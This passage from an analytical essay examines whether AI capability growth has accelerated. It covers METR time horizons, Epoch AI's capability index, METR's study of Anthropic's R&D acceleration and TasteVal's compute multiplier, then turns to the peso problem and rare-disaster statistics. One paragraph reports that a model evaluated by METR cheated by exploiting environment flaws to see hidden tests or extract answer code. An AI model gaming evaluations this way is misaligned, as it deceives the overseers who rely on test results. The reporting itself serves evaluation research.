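We can compare the two growth rates by using each to forecast the time horizons of models released after March 2025. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reported that fitting the trend only to 2024 and 2025 data would move the forecast date for AI completing month-long tasks about 2.5 years earlier. The paper gives the faster doubling time, for 2024 models, as 104 days (about three months). The widely quoted figure of four months appears in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025).

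The table starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at its new-suite value of 60 minutes. Forecasts and measurements are in hours:

| Model | Doubling every 212 days | Every four months | Every 104 days | Measured (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.6 (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 5.3 (2.8–12.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 12.0 (5.3–66) |

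Forecasts from the long-run rate were too low for all three models. They were slightly below the 95% intervals for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and about 40% below the lower end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. Forecasts from both faster rates fell within the intervals, and the 104-day rate was closest overall. The short window gave better forecasts in this case, although Kwa and colleagues, who had only six models from 2024 and 2025, had warned that its rate was not robust enough to extrapolate.

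But measured growth during the faster period was uneven. The horizon doubled every 89 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, every 188 days from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, which is close to the long-run rate, and about every 63 days from there to Claude Opus 4.6. Two jumps of roughly one doubling each, on top of the long-run trend, would fit the data about as well as a lasting change in the growth rate. The measurement errors are large enough that the uneven pace could also be noise around a smooth trend.

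The comparison between the two Claude Opus models also mixes two versions of METR's calculation. The 12.0 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the March 2026 correction, but the 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 predates it. A full 20% correction would lower Opus 4.5's horizon to 4.3 hours, slightly below the four-month forecast.

Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is especially sensitive to the choice of tasks. Leaving out the publicly available ones, about 15% of the suite, lowers it to 7.2 hours. Almost all of that difference comes from a few machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0% to 50% of the time, compared with 86% to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. The improvement may well be real, since Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised these.

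Adjusting for noise in the human times lowers the estimated time horizon further. METR's analysis suggests that most of the researchers' estimates of task length are within a factor of four of the true value, and that those for the longest tasks are probably too high. A rough correction lowers Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7.6 hours on the full suite and 5.3 hours on private tasks alone. The 5.3-hour figure is almost midway, on a logarithmic scale, between the 212-day forecast of 3.1 hours and the 104-day forecast of 10.0 hours. METR considers the correction very uncertain, and a fair comparison would require making the same adjustments to the forecasts' starting point.

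The two models are also not independent tests of the trend, because they come from the same company and share much of their development, and METR measured them on largely the same tasks. In 2025, measured progress depended on even fewer tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original suite had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models were that year. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could have improved its score by training on similar problems, even unintentionally.

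### The suite's ceiling

A reliable estimate of a model's time horizon requires tasks that the model often fails. Without them, the results provide little evidence of where its success rate falls to 50%, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the success curve. METR's suite has 228 tasks, but none is longer than 30 hours and, according to The Decoder, only five are 16 hours or longer.

Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to this limit. When METR changed the model's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours, even though the changed results were better. In the original results, a few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the whole curve and moved its 50% point towards longer tasks. Lee (April 2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could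 therefore be a statistical artefact.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and labelled measurements above that length unreliable. Taken at face value, this lower bound implies at least four doublings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and May 2026, or one every 110 days or less. If a forecaster entered 16 hours as an exact value, the trend could appear to slow only because the suite had too few longer tasks.

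Time horizon estimates can also depend on how METR treats cheating. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard setup. In some runs the model exploited flaws in the test environment to see hidden tests or extract source code containing details of the answer. The estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted these attempts, and METR did not consider any of the figures reliable. That range covers 4.6 doublings, or about 13 months of growth at the 2024 rate and two and a half years at the 2019 rate.

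The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so the lack of long tasks affects it less. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, well within the suite's range. But it depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. For recent models, METR found that reasonable alternatives to its logistic curve could raise the 80% horizon by as much as 100% and lower the 50% horizon by up to 35%.

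METR warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. By early September 2026, the chart had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 that month, it used five other tasks, including a constrained competition to speed up the training of a small language model. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, which is a narrower question than where the model belongs on the long-run trend.

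Some analysts have used newer models' scores on broader capability indexes to estimate their time horizons. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, that the strongest models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, but objects that such figures describe performance on benchmark tasks. Using data on work inside AI companies, he calculates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. These figures are based on different tasks and count human time differently, so they can't be added to METR's data. But they do suggest that a forecast of METR's horizon could be accurate and still greatly overstate what models can do in everyday research.

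In November 2026, METR updated its chart to include much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. The new tasks let METR test models on harder work than it could in May, but they again change how horizons are measured. To compare growth before and after the update, a forecaster also needs older models' horizons on the new tasks.

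## Capability indexes from 2024 to 2026: one-off jump or faster growth

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI capabilities had accelerated on four measures: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematical ability built from several tests, an index of WeirdML V2 scores, and the ECI. Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. For the other three, the most accurate forecasts came from a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The reasoning line started higher and rose roughly two to three times as fast, so there was both a jump and faster growth.

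### Testing eight curves on later models

Epoch AI compared eight curves. The simplest was a single straight line. The pair of lines allowed a break, as did a line that could bend once if the bend improved the BIC. The other five speed up gradually, and range from a line with a small logarithmic term to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

A flexible curve will often fit past scores better than a straight line even if it predicts worse, so Epoch AI judged each curve by its forecasts. For the ECI, it first fitted the curves to data up to June 2024 and predicted later scores. It then added the next observation, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this to the end of the record. The main test was the typical error on models released within six months of the last observation in the fit. Epoch AI chose this six-month window in advance to balance a realistic forecasting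 distance against the short record.

Six months is a short test for curves that people may use to forecast years ahead. Suppose a straight line and a curve both start out rising 14 points a year, and the curve's growth rate then increases by 4 points a year each year. They differ by half a point after six months and by 50 points after five years. On any single measure, several of the accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

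Epoch AI tested whether single models decided the ranking by removing observations and checking whether another curve then came out ahead. It also prepared the data in four ways and reached the same main conclusions with each. One of the four interpolates day by day between record-setting models, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

Splitting the data by model type involves some hindsight, because by 2026 reasoning models were already known to have done well. Zivot and Andrews raised the same objection to Perron's break dates. But the arrival of a new type of model could plausibly cause a break, while a date chosen only from the curve comes with no explanation. The cause is still uncertain because, within a few months, developers gave models more computing power to answer each question, used more reinforcement learning, and trained models to write out their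 reasoning.

WeirdML may not show the acceleration because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers can train models more easily on such tasks, so work with less clear-cut answers may not have sped up as much.

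### How much was jump and how much was slope

Epoch AI has since extended the ECI record into summer 2026. The highest score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Least-squares lines through the record-setting models in each group are about 4.7 points apart in September 2024, or roughly nine months of progress at the slower rate. The gap grows to about 20 points by September 2026, so the original jump makes up less than a quarter of it.

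But the slower rate for non-reasoning models depends heavily on GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023. Almost a year later, the record was still only 126.5. Over the following year, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points. Leaving out GPT-4 raises the slope for non-reasoning models from about 6 to 11 points a year and lowers the ratio of the reasoning slope to the non-reasoning slope from 2.2 to 1.3.

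GPT-4 was itself a large step up, scoring 13 points more than the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an update of OpenAI's previous generation. A window that opens with GPT-4 therefore has a flatter trend because it starts from an unusually high score, as happened with AlphaGo Zero in the training-compute data. A forecaster who thinks such steps will recur should count GPT-4's step as part of normal growth, which makes the later acceleration look smaller.

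As with METR's time horizons, the timing suggests that reasoning models were not the only cause of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the ECI's growth rate rose by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. It also found a 40% rise in the growth rate of METR's time horizon, but dated it to October 2024. The April date fits the rapid gains among non-reasoning models that year.

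### Claude Mythos Preview

The next apparent break came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic measures its models on the AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's index, the ECI. The AECI includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days later, compares that model and Mythos Preview with the company's earlier trend. A line through eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or roughly five months ahead. Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above it, within the margin of error.

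If Mythos Preview was just a larger model, the jump could be a one-off. Leaked information described a new tier of models larger than Opus. Moving to a larger size can raise scores at once without making later models improve any faster, and the gain lasts only as long as the company keeps training models of that size. Opus 4.7 fits this explanation because it came from the existing tier and was still close to the old trend line.

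However, Opus 4.7 is only weak evidence against faster growth, because Mythos Preview had little time to speed up Anthropic's research before Opus 4.7 came out. Anthropic attributed the jump to human research but gave no details. New methods could raise the growth rate if they keep producing gains, or cause a single jump if those gains run out quickly.

The system card for Mythos Preview estimated how much growth had accelerated, using two possible break dates:

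| Break at the release of | Earlier growth, points a year | Later growth, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the break by ten weeks more than doubles the estimated new rate. Both later windows end with Mythos Preview, and the shorter one contains almost nothing else, so its annual rate mostly reflects a single jump. That rate would add 67 points in the following year, compared with about 16 if Mythos Preview was a one-off and growth returned to its earlier rate.

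Comparing models from the same tier helps separate a change in model size from faster progress. On the public ECI, Anthropic's Opus models improved by 13.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Opus 4.5 in November 2025. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 in July 2026, they improved by 17.5 points a year, 1.3 times as fast. Over those eight months, the higher rate added 2.7 points more than the earlier rate would have, which is about the margin of error on a single model's score. Models with the same tier name can also differ in size, so this comparison gives only modest support for faster growth.

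### METR's study of Anthropic

Later models' scores make it easier to tell a one-off jump from faster growth. If Anthropic's index normally rises by 13.6 points a year but rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025, it would have been about 6 points above the old trend when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about six months later. A one-off jump of 5.8 points would have put it at almost the same level. By October 2026, the index would be about 12 points above the old trend with faster growth, but still only 5.8 points above it after a one-off jump.

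Some of those later models appear in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including scores for models the company had not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of these were code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and finished training between July and October 2026. This study is the source of METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before.

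The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported a lower estimate, an acceleration of 1.7 times. According to Infobae, METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included unreleased models. The newsletter thezvi argues that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress, but that the internal models rule this out because their scores kept rising quickly after the jump.

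Unreleased models also complicate dating, because a company may finish training a model months before releasing it. If an analyst dates older models by their release and newer ones by the end of training, the newer ones appear further ahead of trend than they are. At 13.6 points a year, a two-month difference adds about 2.3 points to their apparent lead. To avoid this, the analyst needs to use the same kind of date for every model.

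Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the all-developer ratio may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, although the 95% interval for the main estimate starts at 1.5.

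Public ECI scores allow a rough check. The table below follows the best score so far, for Anthropic and for all developers, starting with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. The first period ends around the start of October 2025 and the second with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Growth is in points a year:

| Developers | To autumn 2025 | From then to June 2026 | Ratio | Ratio if the second period ends in August 2026 |
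|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9 | 22.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| All | 14.8 | 18.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Anthropic also accelerated more than the industry as a whole on the public scores. Neither record rose in the eight weeks between Claude Fable 5 and the beginning of August, so extending the second period to include them lowers both ratios. A stronger model soon afterwards would raise them. When the recent window covers less than a year, whether growth appears to have accelerated can depend on the timing of one release.

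Part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up. At the end of September 2025, its best public score was 146.9, compared with 150.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5. By June 2026, Anthropic held the record. Closing that gap of about 3 points accounts for a fifth of its gain over the period. This fits METR's caution that the earlier growth may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal rate was 25% higher than measured, an acceleration of 1.9 times would shrink to 1.5 times.

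But a slow baseline doesn't affect the recent growth rate. A forecaster who expects Anthropic to continue at 26 points a year (1.9 × 13.6) gets the same forecast whatever the baseline was. The baseline matters if the forecaster expects growth to return to it or to accelerate again by the same proportion.

The industry's total growth can also speed up while each company grows at a constant rate. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this effect in AI companies' revenue. OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share rose, growth in the total went from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025. Similarly, a trend line that tracks the best model from any company becomes steeper when a faster-improving company takes the lead, even if that company's rate of improvement has not changed.

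### What outsiders can't check

Whether the faster growth will last depends partly on its cause. According to uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR is confident that Anthropic did not achieve the acceleration by scaling up training compute faster than before. This counts against a one-off jump from larger training runs. METR thinks most of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Infobae reports that METR puts AI's share at about 80%, with great uncertainty.

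If AI assistance is the main cause, growth could stay fast or accelerate further as models improve, but the gains could run out if much of the growth came from other changes in late 2025. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop further progress within 12 months. It was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence for these judgements, because METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include METR's analysis of bottlenecks, according to thezvi. The redactions also limited how METR could present more detailed estimates of acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Public scores can partly show whether Anthropic's growth sped up, but they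 can't show how much of the change came from AI.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. That is a plausible reason to withhold them, but a forecaster still has to rely on METR's judgement. METR thought the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times for the true acceleration. Applied to a normal rate of 13.6 points, that range means growth of 18 to 41 points in the next year.

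### Two measures from the same experiments

The choice of measure can also determine whether there is a break. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. In each run, the model described the experiments it wanted, and the same separate AI agent always wrote and ran the code. The model could use up to 40 hours of computing time on one Nvidia H100 chip. They tested 20 models on eight tasks, usually with six runs per task. They recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

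The same runs were scored in two ways. The performance multiplier compares final results on a scale where, for each task, a simple starting solution counts as 0 and the expert's result as 1. The compute multiplier compares how much computing time the model and the expert needed to reach the same result. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

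These measures can differ greatly because most runs improve more slowly as they go on. Suppose an expert's score is 0.9 after 10 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that is 0.1 ahead at every point scores 1.0 after 10 hours and 1.1 after 40. Its final score is only 10% better than the expert's, but its compute multiplier is 4.

Jaffe and Sherburn found that growth in the compute multiplier accelerated sharply in December 2025. The multiplier had doubled every 14.0 months until then (95% interval 6.6 to 54) and doubled every 3.0 months afterwards (1.7 to 5.0). Final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period and showed no significant break. At its recent rate, the multiplier would grow 16-fold in a year, compared with about 1.8-fold for final scores.

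The compute multiplier is useful for estimating how much computing time better experimental choices could save, while the performance multiplier is more relevant to how good a result a model can reach with a fixed budget. Final scores show no significant break, but the trend from 20 models and eight tasks is noisy, so a smaller break could have gone undetected.

To look for a break, Jaffe and Sherburn used a Chow test, which compares a single line with separate lines before and after a given date. In its standard form, the test statistic is

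F = [(S − S1 − S2)/2] / [(S1 + S2)/(n − 4)]

Here n is the number of models, S is the sum of squared distances from the single line, and S1 and S2 are the corresponding sums for the two separate lines. A large F means that splitting the data reduces the error by much more than expected from adding two parameters.

Jaffe and Sherburn fitted the trend to 17 models that were at the frontier when released. A single line explained 82% of the variation in the logarithm of the compute multiplier, and separate lines before and after a break date explained 96%. These figures give an F-statistic of about 23. If Jaffe and Sherburn had chosen the date in advance, and the errors were independent and normally distributed, an F-statistic above 3.8 would occur only 5% of the time without a break.

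But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the date by scanning possible dates for the strongest break, which they found at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Like Zivot and Andrews's search, theirs therefore needs a stricter threshold. In large samples, searching the middle 70% of a record raises the 5% threshold for F from 3.0 to about 5.9. Their F of 23 is still far above that, and they report a bootstrap p-value below 0.001.

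Searching for the break date also makes the estimated growth rates less certain, because different tasks or runs might have given another date. Jaffe and Sherburn accounted for this by resampling the tasks and runs 1,000 times and choosing the break date again each time. Their intervals for the old and new doubling times still don't overlap. Resampling can't correct for a bias that affects every task, such as the choice of tasks that a computer can score quickly.

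They partly tested that bias by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. This roughly halved the compute multiplier for both models they tried, Opus 4.5 and Opus 5. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, the multiplier rose eightfold with the normal tasks and about ninefold with hidden scoring. Four tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but the growth persisted with hidden scoring.

The compute multiplier also accelerated more than general capability did. When Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the multiplier against the ECI instead of time, it doubled every 15.7 points before GPT-5.2 and every 4.6 points afterwards. A forecaster who assumed a constant relationship between the ECI and research skill would have missed this change even with a perfect forecast of the ECI.

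Using the faster rate substantially changes the results of the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI could automate its own development. In one version, it raised from 51% to 88% the chance that better research judgement alone makes each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. The median date for superintelligent AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations because they assume that the trend since December 2025 continues and that unmeasured research skills improve equally fast.

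### What a point on an index is worth

The compute multiplier has a clear unit, because doubling it means reaching the same result in half the computing time. Index points have no such unit, and the distance between two scores depends on the statistical model that produces them. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the ECI to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as one from 85 to 100.

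Epoch AI built its maths index with a model of this kind. The chance that an AI model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how strongly the chance of success depends on ability. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and a second unit raises it to 88%. The formula treats the two steps as equal. An analyst could replace θ with another quantity that rises with it, such as e^θ, and adjust the formula so that every prediction stays the same. A straight trend on the old scale would then be curved on the new one.

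Modest changes of scale can remove an acceleration. Suppose an index reads 130, 140 and 154 at yearly intervals, so its growth rises from 10 points a year to 14. If each point above 140 represents about 30% less progress than a point below it, the rate of progress was constant. An acceleration of 1.9 times would disappear only if points in the upper range represented about half as much progress as those in the lower range.

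Comparing dates instead of points avoids some of this problem. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 136.6 on the ECI in September 2024, and no non-reasoning model matched it until GPT-4.5, five and a half months later. That lead would be the same on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. OpenAI took about 8.5 months to go from a score of 150 to about 162, starting with GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic covered the same range in 6.5 months, starting with Opus 4.5 that November. The spacing of the scale can't explain Anthropic's faster pace, though Anthropic may have benefited from going second.

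Agreement between indexes is also weaker evidence of a change in growth than it seems. The AECI is a variant of the ECI, and Epoch AI took several of the tests in its maths index from its own benchmark collection. Even measures with different questions cover many of the same AI models, which developers may have trained on similar tasks. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a shared measurement problem could explain why both the ECI and METR's time horizon accelerated in 2024. If the errors in three equally precise measures have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them gives only as much information as 1.15 independent measures. A forecaster who treated the three as independent would be far too confident that growth had changed.

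## The Mexican peso and economic disasters: samples without the rare event

From 1954 to August 1976, Mexico held its currency at 12.5 pesos to the dollar. Any data window inside those 22 years showed no trend and no volatility, so a forecaster who extrapolated it would have given a devaluation no chance. Currency traders thought one was possible, and this showed in forward rates, which Hansen and Hodrick define as exchange rates that a contract fixes now for a transaction on a later date. The forward price of a dollar stayed above 12.5 pesos, and it repeatedly turned out to be higher than the actual price when the contract came due. *Case* (2017), an account of the crisis on a trade blog, reports that Mexican officials agreed on 31 August 1976 to devalue to 20.5 pesos per dollar, which raised the price of a dollar by 64%.

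Economists named the peso problem after this episode. It is the bias that arises when a sample does not include a rare event that people rightly thought possible.

### Why sound forecasts looked biased

Suppose traders knew that each quarter brought a 5% chance of a devaluation from 12.5 to 20.5 pesos. If they set the forward price equal to the average outcome, a three-month contract would cost

0.95 × 12.5 + 0.05 × 20.5 = 12.90 pesos

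In a quarter without a devaluation, this price is 0.40 pesos too high. In the quarter of the devaluation, it is 7.60 pesos too low. A 5% chance means one devaluation in twenty quarters on average. The 19 errors of 0.40 pesos offset the one of 7.60, so the forecasts are unbiased.

An economist who tested the forecasts after 19 quiet quarters would wrongly conclude that they were biased, because every error so far had the same sign. If the errors also varied by about 0.2 pesos for other reasons, their average would be nearly nine standard errors from zero. Once the sample includes the devaluation, the average error is zero, but its standard error is 0.40 pesos. That is as large as the bias the economist was looking for, so the test has very little power to detect it.

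Krasker (1980), in *The 'peso problem' in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets*, argued that standard tests of forward markets are not always valid when there is a small chance of a large change in the exchange rate. He studied the market between the German mark and the pound during the German hyperinflation. Traders who allowed for a sudden end to the inflation would have expected the mark to fall less than it did, month after month. A peso problem can therefore make forecasts look too optimistic as well as too pessimistic.

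Evans, in *Peso Problems*, defines the problem through possible discrete shifts in the distribution of future shocks. This definition would include a lasting change in growth or volatility as well as a one-off jump.

Forward prices are useful evidence about a devaluation that has not happened, but they don't measure its probability directly. The gap of 0.40 pesos could reflect a 5% chance of an 8-peso rise or a 10% chance of a 4-peso rise. Part of the gap may also be a premium that traders charge for bearing the risk. If that premium were 0.10 pesos, the chance of an 8-peso rise would be 3.75% rather than 5%.

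The longer the quiet period, the harder it is to explain the failed forecasts as a peso problem. If the risk of devaluation were 5% per quarter, there would be a 38% chance of going 19 quarters without one, but only a 1% chance of going the 89 quarters from 1954 to 1976. If traders were right about a risk of that size, it must have been lower in the early years. *Case* gives a reason why it may have risen. Mexico protected its dollar reserves by taking on short-term foreign debt, and the repayments threatened to use up its future foreign currency earnings. No analysis of the exchange rate itself could have found this warning in Mexico's debts.

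### What zero events allow a forecaster to infer

A record without the event still limits how common the event can be. If the chance is p in each of n independent periods, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is approximately

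p = 3/n

For 22 years without a devaluation, the approximate upper bound is 13.6% a year and the exact bound is 12.7%. The peso's whole history at 12.5 to the dollar was therefore compatible with devaluations as often as every eight years on average. Monthly data would not lower the bound, because about 268 months without a devaluation give 1.1% a month, which is again about 13% a year. For a seven-year record, roughly the length of METR's, the exact bound is 35% a year.

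An upper bound is not a best estimate, and the observed frequency of zero is a poor one. Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After k events in n periods, the average value of p is then (k + 1)/(n + 2), or

1/(n + 2)

when there have been no events. For the peso this is 1/24, or 4.2% a year. With a short record, however, the answer depends on the unit of time. Before seeing any data, a forecaster who applies the rule to years gives the event a 50% chance in the first year. One who applies it to months gives it a 92% chance in the same year.

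A Poisson model avoids that difficulty by working with a rate per year, λ, at which events arrive independently. A convenient way to express prior knowledge about λ is a gamma distribution with two parameters, a and b, which acts like an earlier record of b years containing a events. After k events in T years, the average estimate of the rate is (a + k)/(b + T). For a known rate, the chance of no event in the next h years is e^(−λh). Averaging this over the uncertain rate gives

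chance of none = ((b + T)/(b + T + h))^(a + k)

The Jeffreys prior sets a = 0.5 and b = 0, so the formula becomes

chance of none = (T/(T + h))^(k + 0.5)

Forecasters often use this prior when they know little, because it gives the same answer whether they work with the rate or with the average waiting time. But it is still a choice. The next table compares it with two other priors that also have b = 0, for a 22-year record and a ten-year forecast. The entries are the chance of at least one event:

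| Prior | No events in 22 years | One event | Five events |
|---|---|---|---|
| a close to 0 (all values of log λ equally likely) | 0% | 31% | 85% |
| a = 0.5 (Jeffreys) | 17% | 43% | 87% |
| a = 1 (all values of λ equally likely) | 31% | 53% | 89% |

After five events, the choice of prior changes the forecast by less than five percentage points. After none, the forecasts range from 0% to nearly one in three. More quiet years lower the nonzero estimates but don't settle the disagreement. After 100 quiet years, the three priors give 0%, 5% (Jeffreys) and 9%. A forecaster whose record contains no events therefore has to base the prior on something other than that record.

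### Widening the sample

*Can Rare Events Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?* (Ghosh and Julliard, 2012) reports that American shares returned an average of about 7 percentage points a year more than short-term government bills over a century, while the standard model of cautious investors predicts less than 1. In 1988, Thomas Rietz proposed that shareholders demanded the extra return because of the small risk of a collapse like the Great Depression. If fewer collapses happened than investors rightly feared, past returns would look too generous, just as the forward price of the dollar looked too high.

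In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, Barro (2006) thought that Rietz's reasoning was correct and that economists had rejected it because the disasters he assumed seemed too frequent and too large. One country's history was not enough to test whether they were, so Barro pooled twentieth-century data from 35 countries: 20 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, plus eight Latin American and seven Asian countries. He defined a disaster as a cumulative fall of at least 15% in real GDP per person over consecutive years, so a five-year wartime collapse counts once. He left out five declines after wars because they mainly reflected cuts in government purchases, while consumer spending generally held up.

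Barro counted 60 disasters in 3,500 country-years, a frequency of 1.7% a year for each country. Output fell by 29% on average, and by 64% in the largest disaster. Because output would normally have grown during those years, the average loss compared with trend was larger, at 35%. The 15% threshold for a disaster is arbitrary, as Barro acknowledges. Another 21 declines were between 10% and 14%, and including them would raise the frequency to 2.3%. Only ten of the 60 disasters reached 45%, a frequency of 0.3% a year.

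Five of the 35 countries had no disaster by this definition: Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Colombia and India. If all the countries had faced the same risk, with an average of 1.7 disasters per century, about six (18%) would be expected to have none. An analyst who used only Swiss or Brazilian data would therefore have seen no disasters in a hundred years, even though the country may have been no safer than the rest.

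Pooling also makes the choice of prior almost irrelevant. With 60 events in 3,500 country-years, all three priors in the table give a country about a 16% chance of a disaster within ten years. But this result depends on the assumptions that the countries share one rate and that their disasters are independent.

The second assumption is clearly wrong, because the two world wars and the Depression account for 47 of the 60 disasters. In a footnote, Barro instead counts these three global shocks, which gives a frequency of 3% a year, though about half of the countries escaped a 15% fall each time. If the 60 disasters were independent, the 95% interval for the yearly rate would be 1.3% to 2.2%. With three global shocks in a century, the Jeffreys prior gives an interval of 0.8% to 8%. The pool therefore contains much less information about how often global catastrophes happen than about how badly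 they affect countries.

The countries may also have different disaster rates. All 11 disasters that began after 1950 were in Latin America and Asia. The OECD countries had none in about 1,000 country-years, so the 3/n rule would put their risk below 0.3% a year. But their earlier shocks were mostly global, so those country-years may provide little more information than 50 independent years, which would only put the risk below 6% a year. Deciding whether rich countries have become safer therefore depends on judging what causes wars and depressions. Technology forecasters must similarly judge whether technologies share one rate when they take a base rate from other technologies.

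### When an unseen event explains too much

Anyone who can choose both the probability and the size of an unseen disaster can explain almost any gap between forecasts and outcomes. Ghosh and Julliard tested how large and frequent disasters would have to be to explain the return on shares, and whether such disasters could plausibly be absent from the historical record.

In the model, γ measures investors' dislike of risk. When consumption falls to a fraction c of its earlier level, an extra dollar becomes (1/c)^γ times as valuable. With γ = 4, an extra dollar is worth 16 times as much after consumption halves. A high γ can explain high returns without any unseen disasters, but economists usually consider values above 10 unreasonable.

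Ghosh and Julliard first allowed the probability of each observed year to differ from its frequency in the data, so that a crash year could count for more than 1/81 of the sample. For 1929–2009, the best-fitting γ was still 28.5. Reweighting can't add a disaster worse than any in the data, so they then replaced the American Depression, in turn, with each of 58 disasters from a sample of 25 countries. None of the substitutes brought γ down to 10, and the median estimate was about 41.

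Ghosh and Julliard then calculated that, to explain the return on shares, a disaster would have to begin in a country every 6.6 years with γ = 4, or every 10.4 years with γ = 10. Barro's frequency is about one every 59 years. They attribute the difference to the earlier calculations, which treated falls that took several years as if they had happened in one.

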